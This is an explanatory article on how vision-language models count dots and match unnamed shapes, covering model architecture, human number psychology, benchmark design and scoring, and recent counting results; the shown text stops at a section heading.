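# How Vision-Language Models Handle Number and Abstract Patterns, and How Their Failures Are Measured

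## What are numerosity and non-semantic patterns, and how does a model process an image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and interpret charts. Many of them have trouble with two much simpler tasks. In one, the image shows 23 black dots scattered over a white background, and the question is how many dots there are. In the other, the image shows one squiggle above four others, and the question is which of the four matches it.

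An adult can usually get both right, given a minute. They make good tests because general knowledge is almost no help with either. If a photograph shows a dog half hidden behind a sofa, a model can say the dog has four legs without finding them in the image, because its training text repeats that fact many times. General knowledge about dots doesn't help it choose between 22 and 23. With a drawing of a star, a model can take a different shortcut by reducing the drawing to the word "star" and then comparing words. No everyday word distinguishes one squiggle from three similar ones, so the model has to compare the shapes themselves.

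Numerosity is the number of items in a set, as a property that an observer can see. A non-semantic pattern is a shape or arrangement with no familiar name or meaning, such as a random squiggle or a grid of dots. Some test images involve both. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of apples, butterflies and human figures, then replaced every object with a plain dot of the same area in the same place. This preserved the count and layout but removed everything nameable about the objects.

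### From image to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a small connecting network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model processes them together with the question and writes the answer.

The encoder first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and represents each as a vector. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how a transformer, a network in which each vector draws on information from the others, refines the patch vectors until they carry both local detail and the wider context of the image. Many models then merge neighboring patches, which shortens the sequence. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, each representing a small square of the image.

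How small depends on the model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3, and *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, gives them for two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. For an 896 × 896 pixel image, they work out as follows.

| Model | Patches | Patches per visual token | Visual tokens | Pixels per visual token |
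|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4,096 | 16 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4,096 | 4 | 1,024 | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3,136 | 4 | 784 | 32 × 32 |

The model then combines the visual tokens with the question into one input. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes this input as (v₁, …, v_N, t₁, …, t_M) for an image with *N* visual tokens and a question with *M* text tokens, where every vector has the same length. The language model component processes the visual tokens much as it processes words. It generates its answer one token at a time. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that, at each step, the model attends only to what comes earlier in the sequence and selects the most probable next token. A correct answer of "23" is therefore the most probable continuation of the text, and the standard design has no separate component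 that keeps count.

Information about a count or a shape can be lost at any step along this path, starting with resizing. The images of Fu and colleagues measure 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and a typical object is about 50 pixels across. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, takes input of 336 × 336 pixels, which shrinks such an object to about 16 pixels, just over the width of one patch. Information can also be lost in the next step, merging. Objects in these images can be little more than five pixels apart, so a single Gemma 3 token can cover parts of several dots. Gemma 3 merges by averaging sixteen vectors, and their order doesn't affect the average, so the arrangement inside the square is preserved only to the extent that the vectors themselves encode position.

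Other designs are meant to keep more detail. Qwen2.5-VL places four neighboring patch vectors side by side and compresses them with a small trained network, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also sends vectors from several encoder layers directly into layers of the language model to give fine detail a second path, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

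Training affects what the vectors contain. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the developers of Qwen2.5-VL first trained its encoder in the style of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and then trained all the parts together on questions about images. Matching captions rewards the encoder for capturing what captions tend to mention, which probably seldom includes an exact count such as 23. LLaVA-1.5 keeps its CLIP encoder fixed, so later training cannot teach the encoder to keep details it discards.

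Even if information about all 23 dots reaches the language model component intact, it is spread over many tokens. The component has to combine it into one total and then produce the right numeral. For the squiggles, it has to match details from two separate regions of the image. A wrong answer alone does not show which of these steps failed.

### How people judge number

Psychologists' studies of such displays supply the human benchmark. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons threw beans into a box and judged at a glance how many had landed there. He made no errors up to four beans, and beyond that his errors were about 0.12 times the number of beans, according to *Aging and Visual Counting* (Li, MacKeben and colleagues, 2010).

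In 1949 Kaufman, Lord, Reese and Volkmann showed observers random patterns of 1 to more than 200 dots for a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to count. The observers made no errors on patterns of up to five or six dots (Miller, 1956). The experimenters called these fast, confident and accurate judgments "subitizing", a word they coined from the Latin for "sudden", and called judgments of larger patterns estimation. Psychologists still disagree about where subitizing ends. *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* (Gosling, Demeyere and Dowker, 2023) lists proposals of three, four and six items. The usual figure is about four.

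Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 104 adults, who saw between one and ten dots for 200 milliseconds, followed by a checkerboard that masked any afterimage. In the youngest group, nearly every answer was right for up to three dots, but only about 20% were right for ten. For younger adults, each extra dot added about 52 milliseconds to the response in the subitizing range and about 359 milliseconds above it. Most people got ten dots wrong but were not far off, with an average answer of 9.0 across all observers.

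That combination of frequent error and small error is typical of the approximate number system, the capacity of humans and animals to estimate larger numbers. Its errors follow Weber's law, which means they grow in proportion to the number being estimated. If an observer's estimates of a set of *n* items scatter around *n* with standard deviation σ, then σ = *w* × *n*, where *w*, the Weber fraction, is constant. If *w* is 0.12, Jevons's value, and the scatter is bell-shaped, the standard deviation is 2.4 for 20 dots and 6 for 50. Rounded to the nearest whole number, an estimate would then equal the true count about one time in six at 20 dots and one time in fifteen at 50.

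Weber's law also implies that how easily an observer can tell two sets apart depends on the ratio of their sizes. *Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) describes two mathematical accounts of this. In one, numbers are evenly spaced on a mental line and the noise increases as they grow. In the other, the noise is constant and the line is logarithmic, so the distance between *a* and *b* is log *a* − log *b* = log(*a*/*b*), which depends only on the ratio. The two accounts make nearly the same predictions about behavior.

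In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) repeatedly showed babies one number of dots, then alternated it with a new number. The babies looked longer at the new number when the two numbers were 8 and 16, but not when they were 8 and 12. Adults can distinguish numbers in ratios as fine as 7 to 8.

Infants, at least, seem to process small sets differently. In an experiment that Feigenson and colleagues review, babies of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter hide crackers in two buckets. They chose the larger quantity when the options were 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, but chose at random between 1 and 4, although that ratio is easy to distinguish. The limit here is the number of separate objects an infant can track, which is about three. Feigenson and colleagues leave open whether adults subitize with this object-tracking system or whether the approximate system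 is precise enough to be right about very small numbers.

Neither system represents exact integers, so a person has to count to know that a set has 23 items. Gelman and Gallistel's 1978 book on children's counting set out five principles that make a count valid. Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How Counting Represents Number*, quote the three that describe how to count: each item gets exactly one number word, the number words always come in the same order, and the last word used gives the number of items in the set (the cardinal principle). The other two are that anything can be counted and that items can be counted in any order.

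Gelman and Gallistel thought that two-year-olds already grasp the rules of counting without learning them. Later studies cast doubt on this. The strongest evidence comes from a task in which a child has to give a puppet a certain number of toy lemons. Many children who can recite the numbers to five cannot hand over five lemons. Sarnecka and Carey tested 73 children aged two to four and found that many who failed at the larger numbers could still count fluently and knew that the last word of a count answers "how many?" But they did not understand that this is because each step along the list adds exactly one item. Reciting the numbers correctly is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model has connected number words with quantities.

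### Sensitivity, estimation and exact counting

Discussions of "number sense" often treat three abilities as one. Sensitivity to quantity means only that a response changes when the number changes. Xu and Spelke's babies showed it, as did the squirrel monkeys that Thomas, Phillips and Young (1999) discuss in *Comparative cognition*, which could tell seven dots from eight although nobody had taught them to tag items in a fixed order. Thomas and colleagues then gave 140 students a similar test. Each display appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the students knew in advance that it would contain one of two neighboring numbers. Five of the 20 students assigned to 8 against 9 reached 90% correct, and two of 20 did so for 10 against 11. Telling two known alternatives apart is much easier than naming a number with no options given.

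Estimation requires giving a number reasonably close to the true size of the set. Exact counting requires the true number, and a counter who applies the counting principles without error will reach it whether there are 23 dots or 230.

A model that answers "47" to a picture of 50 dots is sensitive to quantity and estimates it well, but it has failed to count the dots. If only exact answers earn credit, "47" scores the same as "3". Good estimation can also be mistaken for counting. Fu and colleagues used twelve set sizes (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100) and had models pick the answer from a list of options. Neighboring sizes all differ by more than the 7-to-8 ratio that adults can detect, so a good enough estimator could score well without counting.

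The same distinction applies inside a model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether they carry some piece of information. Fu and colleagues left the model unchanged, averaged the patch vectors at each layer, and trained a classifier to recover the number of dots from the average. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily separable form, but not that later layers use it. With set sizes so far apart, it also doesn't show that the vectors distinguish 23 from 24.

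Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It could help with counting in particular, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so a written list of items can serve as a running tally. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, compared prompts that asked for a single number with prompts that asked the model to think step by step first. The comparison is imperfect because some models generate hidden reasoning even when the prompt asks only for a number.

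Before vision-language models became common, researchers already disagreed about whether neural networks have any number sense. Jia and colleagues cite studies from 2012, 2019 and 2020 in which units that respond to number emerged spontaneously in networks. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, argued that deep learning on its own cannot acquire the concept of number. Their network, trained on pictures of one to six white circles, was almost perfect on new circles of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to 45% on triangles and 42% when they swapped the colors of circles and background. In a follow-up that weakens their claim, they converted all the images to outlines and retrained the network on varied shapes. It was then right at least 92% of the time for every number except five, for which it was right 79% of the time.

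## How can a test isolate number or pattern from everything else?

The network that Wu and colleagues trained on white circles counted new white circles almost perfectly, but counted triangles correctly less than half the time. Part of what it had learned depended on how its training images looked, not on how many shapes they contained. Every test of number similarly risks confusing number with other features, because changing the number of items in an image always changes something else about it.

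### What else changes with the number

Adding dots to an image usually increases the dark area, packs the dots more tightly and widens the outline around them. Psychologists measure the outline with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the dots. An observer who judged only the dark area would still give higher answers for larger sets, and could appear to be judging number.

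Some of this is unavoidable. The total area of a set is the number of items times the average area of an item, and the area of the hull is the number of items times the space available to each, according to the definitions in *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments*. Logarithms turn the first relation into a sum:

log(total area) = log(number) + log(item area)

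If the number of items in an image goes up, either their total area must go up or the items must shrink. Likewise, either the outline around the group must expand or the items must sit closer together. A test designer can choose which of these cues change but can't keep them all constant.

These cues affect people too. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) asked 29 adults to estimate the number of dots in images shown for 300 milliseconds, each containing 12 to 44 dots. No single cue rose or fell steadily with number across the images, so participants had no reason to use any of them. Yet for 28 dots, the average estimate was still 2.8 dots lower when the dots covered a relatively large area than when they covered a small one, and 1.1 dots higher when the outline was large. Gebuis and Reynvoet concluded that people have no sense of number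 separate from these cues, and estimate by weighing several of them. Which cue matters most depends on the task. *Congruency effects in dot comparison tasks* reports that the outline influenced judgments across age groups and display times, while dot area influenced adults only when the display was short.

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) varied number, size and spacing independently, then fitted a statistical model to estimate the weight of each in an observer's choices. Forty adults and 144 small neural networks judged the same images, choosing which of two had more dots. The adults were right 83% of the time. Number had by far the largest weight in their choices, but only five showed no bias from size or spacing. The networks had first learned from unlabeled dot images. After one pass through those images,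 their choices followed the total perimeter of the dots more closely than the number of dots, and after 200 passes they followed number most closely. People and networks can be sensitive to number and still be biased by other cues, so a good test has to measure how much each contributes.

Photographs add further problems because objects hide one another, which can make even the true count debatable, and many things come in familiar totals, such as a dog's legs, which a model can give without counting. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) found in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* that small numbers are much more common than large ones in the captions of two big training collections. A model that leans toward small answers will therefore probably do well on everyday scenes. Realism can also raise scores. According to *Counting Circuits*, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the exact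 count for 88.8% of photorealistic generated images of animals, cars and people, but for only 73.2% of images of plain black dots, with one to ten items per image in both sets.

### Six versions of the same picture

The benchmark of Fu and colleagues shows that controlled images can separate some properties but not others. It has 50 images for each combination of six conditions, three kinds of object, and twelve set sizes from 1 to 100, or 10,800 images in total. All have a plain white background, and no two objects overlap.

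The objects' size and layout vary across three conditions. In the baseline, every object has an area of 50 × 50 pixels and a random position, so total area grows in proportion to number. In the size-incongruent condition, the objects together always cover 250,000 pixels, so each one shrinks as the number grows.

| Items | Baseline: item width | Baseline: total area | Size-incongruent: item width | Size-incongruent: total area |
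|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 px | 2,500 px² | 500 px | 250,000 px² |
| 10 | 50 px | 25,000 px² | 158 px | 250,000 px² |
| 100 | 50 px | 250,000 px² | 50 px | 250,000 px² |

In the space-incongruent condition, objects keep their baseline size but have to fit inside an outline of roughly constant perimeter, so larger sets are more crowded.

The other three conditions keep the baseline's positions and sizes but remove details of appearance. Fu and colleagues first replace each object with a flat silhouette in its main color, then replace the silhouettes with colored dots, and finally turn the dots gray. Comparing each condition with the one before it shows what texture, shape and color each contribute.

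Because of the logarithm rule, no single condition isolates number. Fixing the total area breaks the link between area and number, but it makes item size a perfect clue to number. An item 500 pixels wide always appears alone, and an item 50 pixels wide always appears in a set of 100. The space-incongruent condition controls the outline, but total area still grows with number, as in the baseline.

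Comparing conditions is more informative. A model that judged only total area could not distinguish any two size-incongruent images, and would be right about one time in twelve. A model that judged only item size would fail in the other five conditions, where item size never changes. Only a model that uses number, or switches skillfully between cues, can do well in all six conditions.

### Scoring an answer

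Exact accuracy is the share of answers that equal the true count, and it treats all wrong answers alike. Other metrics measure how wrong they are. Suppose a model answers five questions like this:

| True count | Answer | Error | Error ÷ true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.20 |

Two of the five answers are right, so exact accuracy is 40%. Off-by-one accuracy, the share of answers within one of the true count, is 60%. Mean absolute error is the average miss, here 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8 items. Normalized absolute error divides each miss by the true count before averaging, which gives 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12. Root mean square error squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root. It is 4.7 here because squaring gives the miss of ten items most of the weight.

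Fu and colleagues also average over the wrong answers only. In this example, that gives an absolute error of 4.7 items and a normalized error of 0.20. These averages measure how large a model's mistakes are but not how often it makes them, so a model with one very large mistake scores worse than a model with hundreds of small ones.

Normalized error suits estimation because of Weber's law, under which an estimator's noise grows in proportion to the number of items. Such an estimator has roughly the same normalized error at 20 items as at 80, but its absolute error is about four times as large at 80.

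The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Testolin and colleagues tested several older models on one to ten objects. GPT-4V and LLaVA had the same normalized error, 0.13, but GPT-4V was exactly right 74% of the time and LLaVA 37%. Gemini Pro had a lower normalized error than either (0.10) but was exactly right only 60% of the time, so GPT-4V's misses were evidently larger. Gemini Pro would be the better choice for a rough count, but not when the count must be exact, where GPT-4V did better.

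Testolin and colleagues also borrow a measure from research on children. A model is an "n-knower" if it answers *n* for at least 67% of the sets of size *n* and for fewer than half of the sets of other sizes. The scale stops at four, so it can't measure much progress. Models with 89% and 60% exact accuracy both qualified as 4-knowers.

Jia and colleagues introduced the counting range, R80, in a study of dot arrays to summarize how exact accuracy falls as sets grow. They measure exact accuracy at each set size and fit a curve that can only stay level or fall. R80 is the largest set size at which the curve is still at 80% or more. Suppose a model scores 100% on five dots, 75% on six, 90% on seven and 50% on eight. The rise from six to seven is probably noise, so the fit averages the two scores and puts both sizes at 82.5%. R80 is then 7, although the raw score at six was below 80%.

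If a model still scores above 80% at the largest size in the test, its R80 is right-censored, meaning we know only that it is at least that large. R80 estimates also depend on a few images near the threshold. Jia and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the images at each size, and one of their confidence intervals runs from 6 to 50 dots.

It is very hard to reach a high R80 by estimating. An estimator with bell-shaped noise of 15% that rounds to the nearest whole number gives the exact count at least 80% of the time only for sets of one or two. To reach an R80 of 20, it would need noise below 2%. A high R80 on random dots is therefore good evidence that a model is doing something more exact than estimating. On regular layouts, however, a model can take a shortcut by multiplying rows by columns.

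Studies differ in how they treat answers that contain no usable number. Jia and colleagues count them as wrong. *Counting Circuits* replaces each with −1, which also inflates the average error. Testolin and colleagues discard them, including 20 from Gemini Pro. Some of those described an image of one apple as containing two things, an apple and a white background.

### Choosing from a list

The same ability can produce very different scores depending on whether the model has to produce a number or pick one, and on how far apart the options are. When shown 46 items, an estimator with 15% noise, the figure Testolin and colleagues use for an ideal human observer, gives estimates centered on 46 with a standard deviation of 6.9. If it has to name the number, it is exactly right about 6% of the time and within one about 17% of the time. If it has to choose between 29, 46 and 74, it picks 46 whenever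 its estimate falls between 37.5 and 60, which happens about 87% of the time. If the options are 45, 46 and 47, it picks 46 about 6% of the time.

So a multiple-choice score means little unless we know how far apart the options are. When the options are close together and there are few things to count, the format may hardly matter. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models how many of a given part an animal or object had, using images that an editing model had altered, such as a rabbit with four ears. The wrong options clustered around the usual number and the altered one, and the researchers shuffled their order. The models were right 49.5% of the time with four options and 46.8% when they had to complete a sentence with the count. On unaltered images, they were right 91.6% and 90.9% of the time.

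Badly designed multiple-choice options can give the answer away. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a control version of a question about volume listed five values in ascending order, with the right one always third. Accuracy was on average 39 points higher than with open answers on the same images. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without any images by always choosing the third option. Shuffling the options removes that shortcut, but their format can still affect results. According to *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), changing only the option labels or the punctuation between options shifted accuracy and often reversed the ranking of models, even after correcting for option order. Multiple-choice scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with scores on open questions.

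The answer format affects people's accuracy too. In *HumanVQA* (2026), people answered the same 192 questions in both formats. They scored between 41% and 58%, depending on the viewing condition, when they chose from the original lists of options, and between 59% and 74% when they chose from two options.

Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness, which is that models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. Alzahrani and colleagues left them out of their benchmark for this reason. *Counting Circuits* describes a test that asked Qwen2.5-VL whether an image contained *K* objects, for every *K* from 0 to 100. The model said "yes" to a narrow range of values for a few separate umbrellas and a wide range for harder scenes, so the width of the range is a plausible measure of uncertainty. But the tendency to answer "yes" could also widen the range for reasons unrelated to number.

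### What NumerosityVLM found

Fu and colleagues asked "How many objects are in this image?" with and without a list of options. They report no scores for the open version because a length limit cut off some answers before they gave a number, so all their headline figures come from multiple choice. The chance level of 8.3% implies that the models chose among all twelve set sizes.

The seven open models split into two groups with nothing in between.

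| Model | Language component | Accuracy | Normalized error, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B | 77.7% | 0.36 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | 71.3% | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna-7B | 27.2% | 1.95 |
| CLIP | small text encoder | 20.4% | 2.97 |
| InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.6% | 2.24 |

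The upper tier averages 77.6% and the lower tier 21.1%. Models in the lower tier tended to repeat the same few numbers whatever the image showed. CLIP can't write text, so it picks the option whose wording best matches the image.

The upper tier's accuracy falls with set size, from 94.9% for one to four items to 85.6% between 5 and 20 and 52.2% between 20 and 100. A model that estimated instead of counting would show the same pattern, and the answer options make the two hard to tell apart. For every set above five, the next smaller option is 26% to 39% below the right answer, so a normalized error of about 0.34 is roughly what a model would get by choosing that option.

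Fu and colleagues also report that every model underestimates sets of more than 50. Only two of the set sizes, 74 and 100, are that large. Because 100 is the highest answer option, any wrong answer for a set of 100 must be too low, so the answer format accounts for part of the effect.

The conditions made much less difference than the gap of about 56 points between the tiers.

| Condition | Upper tier | Lower tier |
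|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size-incongruent | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Space-incongruent | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Colored dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Gray dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

The upper tier did slightly better when total area no longer varied with number, so these models can't be relying on total area. Crowding the items into a fixed outline made no significant difference to either tier. The upper tier lost almost six points when silhouettes replaced the objects, then recovered when dots replaced the silhouettes. Familiarity can't explain the drop, since dots look even less like the original objects than silhouettes do.

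The lower tier gained 12 points in the size-incongruent condition, probably because of item size. Every set smaller than 100 has larger items there than in the baseline. CLIP shrinks each image to 224 pixels across and cuts it into patches 32 pixels wide. A baseline object becomes about 11 pixels wide, a third of a patch, while an object in a size-incongruent set of 11 becomes about 33 pixels wide and fills a patch. Weak models may fail partly because the objects are too small for them, or they may have used item size as a clue. The test design doesn't separate these explanations.

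Fu and colleagues compared the influence of each factor using an analysis of variance on whether each answer was right. They report partial omega squared, which estimates the share of variation that one factor accounts for once the other factors' contributions are set aside. It was 0.325 for the model, 0.005 for the condition and 0.001 for the kind of object. The paper attributes the first figure to architecture, which goes too far because the models also differ in size and training. InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B belong to the same family and have the same type of vision encoder, yet their scores are more than 60 points apart. The figure also depends on which models are tested. It would be much smaller without the three weak models, because the other four differ by only 13 points.

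Linear probes suggest that the weaker models' errors arise in the language model component. Fu and colleagues trained the probes on the colored-dot images, at every stage from the first visual layer to the last layer of the language model. In both the stronger and weaker models, the set size was readable from early in the vision encoder through to its end. The models differed in the last layers of the language model, where the stronger ones kept the information in a structured form and the weaker ones lost it.

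The early part of that result is weaker than it looks, because the dots in those images all have the same area. A set of one covers 0.24% of the canvas and a set of 100 covers 24%, so a probe that detected only how much of the image the dots cover could distinguish all twelve sizes. Averaging the patch vectors, as Fu and colleagues did, preserves that quantity well. *Counting Circuits* makes a similar point about simple synthetic images, on which a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed anything. Testing the probe on dots whose total area stays constant would control for this, but none of the six conditions contains such dots. The objection applies less to the late divergence, since both tiers start with the same information, whatever it is. But the late divergence is a correlation, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and other probing studies have tried to establish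 the cause.

In a last analysis, Fu and colleagues tested the language model components without any images. They gave each one the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 100, took its internal vector at the twelfth layer, and found the direction along which the hundred vectors differed most. In the upper tier, the numbers lay almost in order along that direction (a rank correlation of 0.92), and their spacing was closer to a logarithmic scale than an even one, as in one of the two accounts of the human number line. The lower tier was less orderly, at 0.64. But this ordering is only loosely linked to counting, since InternVL3-1B, the worst counter of the seven, had a rank correlation of 0.81 and a good logarithmic fit.

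### Patterns without names

Tests of non-semantic patterns face the same difficulty as tests of number. A model may fail to match two squiggles because they have no names, or because they are small, intricate or hard to tell apart. The usual remedy is to repeat the same task with patterns that can be named.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested models on squiggles, using ten familiar shapes, such as a star and a circle, as controls. A program made each squiggle by placing random points and drawing a smooth curve through them, with more points producing a more complicated curve. A model sees a reference shape in one image and four candidates in another, so chance is 25%, and nothing hides or distorts the shapes. The team also compared celebrity faces with those of invented people. They generated both sets of pictures with the same image model so that any artifacts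 would be shared, and used faces from a single demographic group so that ethnicity and gender would not be clues. They also checked that each model recognized the celebrities it was supposed to know.

However, the two sets of shapes differ in more than their names. A star and a circle are easy to tell apart, while two random squiggles can look very alike. When Shahgir and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for each shape instead of using their written answers, the three Qwen models they tested scored 100% on familiar shapes but only 74% to 92% on squiggles. Some of the gap in the written answers must therefore come from the squiggles being harder to distinguish. A cleaner control in the same work keeps the squiggles and changes only their names, by teaching a model an arbitrary word for each one.

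*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) addresses a different shortcut, in which a model answers from only part of an image. A model can often tell a circle from a square by looking at one small piece of the edge, and it can solve some mazes by finding a single open route without taking in the rest. To make images in which no small piece reveals the answer, *TopoPerception* uses topology, the properties of a figure that survive stretching and bending, such as which parts connect and how many holes there are.

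Their program joins the points of an *n* × *n* grid into a random branching network and draws it as an image 4*n* + 1 pixels on a side. Larger values of *n* make the structure finer and the task harder. The number of possible networks grows roughly as e to the power 1.17*n*², so a model could not memorize them all even if some leaked into its training data. Fixed test sets lack this protection, and *NumerosityVLM*, the public description of Fu and colleagues' dataset, warns that training on its images may compromise the results.

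The question and its five options never change, so the text carries no information about the right answer. Three options correspond to the three classes of image, and the other two are never correct. A model that guesses among all five options scores about 20%, and one that chooses only among the three real classes without using the image scores about 33.3%. Each level of difficulty has 300 images, so a score has to exceed 33.3% by five or six points to be good evidence that the model uses the image.

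### People, pixels and prompts

Even with controlled images, a test's validity depends on its human baseline. *Counting Circuits* contrasts the models' errors on up to ten dots with the perfect accuracy that people can achieve, which is reasonable if people have time to count. People who see the dots only briefly, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, get most sets of ten wrong. Whether models fall short of people depends on which condition is the right comparison, and brief viewing may be the fairer one for a model that answers immediately with a single number. Testolin and colleagues avoid the issue by comparing models with an ideal observer, a formula that assumes no errors up to four and errors that follow Weber's law above that. They did not give their test to people.

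Taking the majority of several people's answers can give a higher accuracy than a typical person would reach alone. Alzahrani and colleagues showed each image to 25 people for a few seconds and report that the majority answer was right for 98.9% of ordinary images and 97.5% of altered ones. If 25 people answered independently and each was right 70% of the time, the majority would still be right on about 98% of images. The results therefore show that the altered images are clear enough for people to agree on, but not that a typical person gets nearly all of them right. Each model answered on its own, without a majority vote.

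Image resolution can also confound a test. According to *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), accuracy drops as objects shrink and distracting objects multiply. In *CIVET* (2025), which tested images from 336 to 1,344 pixels wide, models generally did better with larger images and in most cases worse with smaller objects. The size of the effect depends on why a model is failing. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), tripling image width from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised the average accuracy of five models by only 2.85 points, from 15.4% to 18.3%, because those models were failing by reporting the familiar number of parts.

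How an image lines up with a model's patches can also affect the model's score. The dot images in *Counting Circuits* are 336 pixels wide and divided into 28-pixel squares, with each dot, 8 pixels across, at the center of a square. A visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers 28 × 28 pixels, so if the model processes the image at its original size, every dot sits in the middle of its own token. LLaVA-1.5 uses 14-pixel patches, so each dot falls on the corner where four patches meet. Qwen2.5-VL was exactly right on 76% of these images and LLaVA-1.5 on 24%. Most of the gap probably has other causes, since LLaVA-1.5 is an older and weaker model, but an image can be perfectly controlled for human viewers and still favor a model whose patches happen to fit it. Shifting the dots by a few pixels at random would remove the problem.

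The wording of a question can also change scores. Testolin and colleagues tried three versions of their question for each model and kept the one that worked best. Most models did best when asked about "things", while BLIP-2 and LLaVA needed the name of the object. Reporting the best of several prompts favors the models, so their poor results are more convincing than they would be from a single prompt. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) tests the effect of wording directly, with prompts ranging from a generic request to count the objects to one that names the pattern on them. On the dot arrays of Jia and colleagues, an instruction to reason first raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36% to 58% exact but cut Qwen3-VL-8B from 52% to 22%.

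## How many items can current models count correctly?

The best models reliably count up to about 150 plain, well-separated dots on a white background, while several others become unreliable at seven or eight. Jia and colleagues measured this in 2026 by testing nine models on 682 images. The images were 302 computer-drawn arrays of 1 to 200 dots, 180 photographs of 2 to 10 objects from the PixMo-Count collection, and 200 photographs of 8 to 80 objects from FSC-147, a standard test set in which annotators marked every object.

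The basic prompt asked for a single number. Every model was almost always right for up to four dots, but their accuracy diverged beyond that. The table gives each model's counting range (R80) with its 95% interval, and its exact accuracy on the 240 images given to all nine models.

| Model | R80 on dots | Dots (1–60) | Photos (2–10 objects) | Photos (8–80 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 100% | 89% | 52% |
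| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 96% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 36% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 52% | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 54% | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 66% | 74% | 22% |

The lowest value, Grok 4.20's R80 of 3, is also one of the least certain. To save money, the researchers showed the model only four images at each set size, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy at that size to 75% and can end the range there. Grok 4.20 got more of the shared dot arrays right than either Qwen model, and its interval extends to 20. Its low R80 probably reflects one or two errors at small set sizes more than an inability to count four dots.

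The two values of 150 are hard to explain by estimation. To be exactly right 80% of the time at 150 dots, an estimator would need noise below 0.3%, compared with about 15% for people. Half of the arrays with more than 60 dots were near-regular grids, where a model could multiply rows by columns, but getting only the grids right would give 50% accuracy. At 200 dots, the next size in the test, both models scored below 80%. Jia and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

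### A single number is not a single glance

Models vary widely in how much hidden reasoning they do to produce a one-number answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for arrays of 150 dots, while the Qwen models generated none. This difference partly explains the gap between them in the table.

Jia and colleagues tested this by switching reasoning off where the provider allowed it. R80 fell from 7 to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 7 to 2 for GPT-5 mini. Reasoning can't be switched off in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which still used about 500 tokens on its lowest setting and had an R80 of 120. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a long range. Grok 4.20 used more hidden tokens than any other model, a median of 1,894, and was well behind the two best Gemini models.

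Asking for visible step-by-step reasoning raised the R80 of Flash-Lite from 7 to 15 but cut that of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 150 to 80. The written answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest why its R80 fell. On the 30 arrays with 80 or more dots, it tallied the dots row by row six times and was right every time. In the other 24 cases, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates. These totals were exact only eight times and were 7.2 too low on average.

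### From dots to crowded photographs

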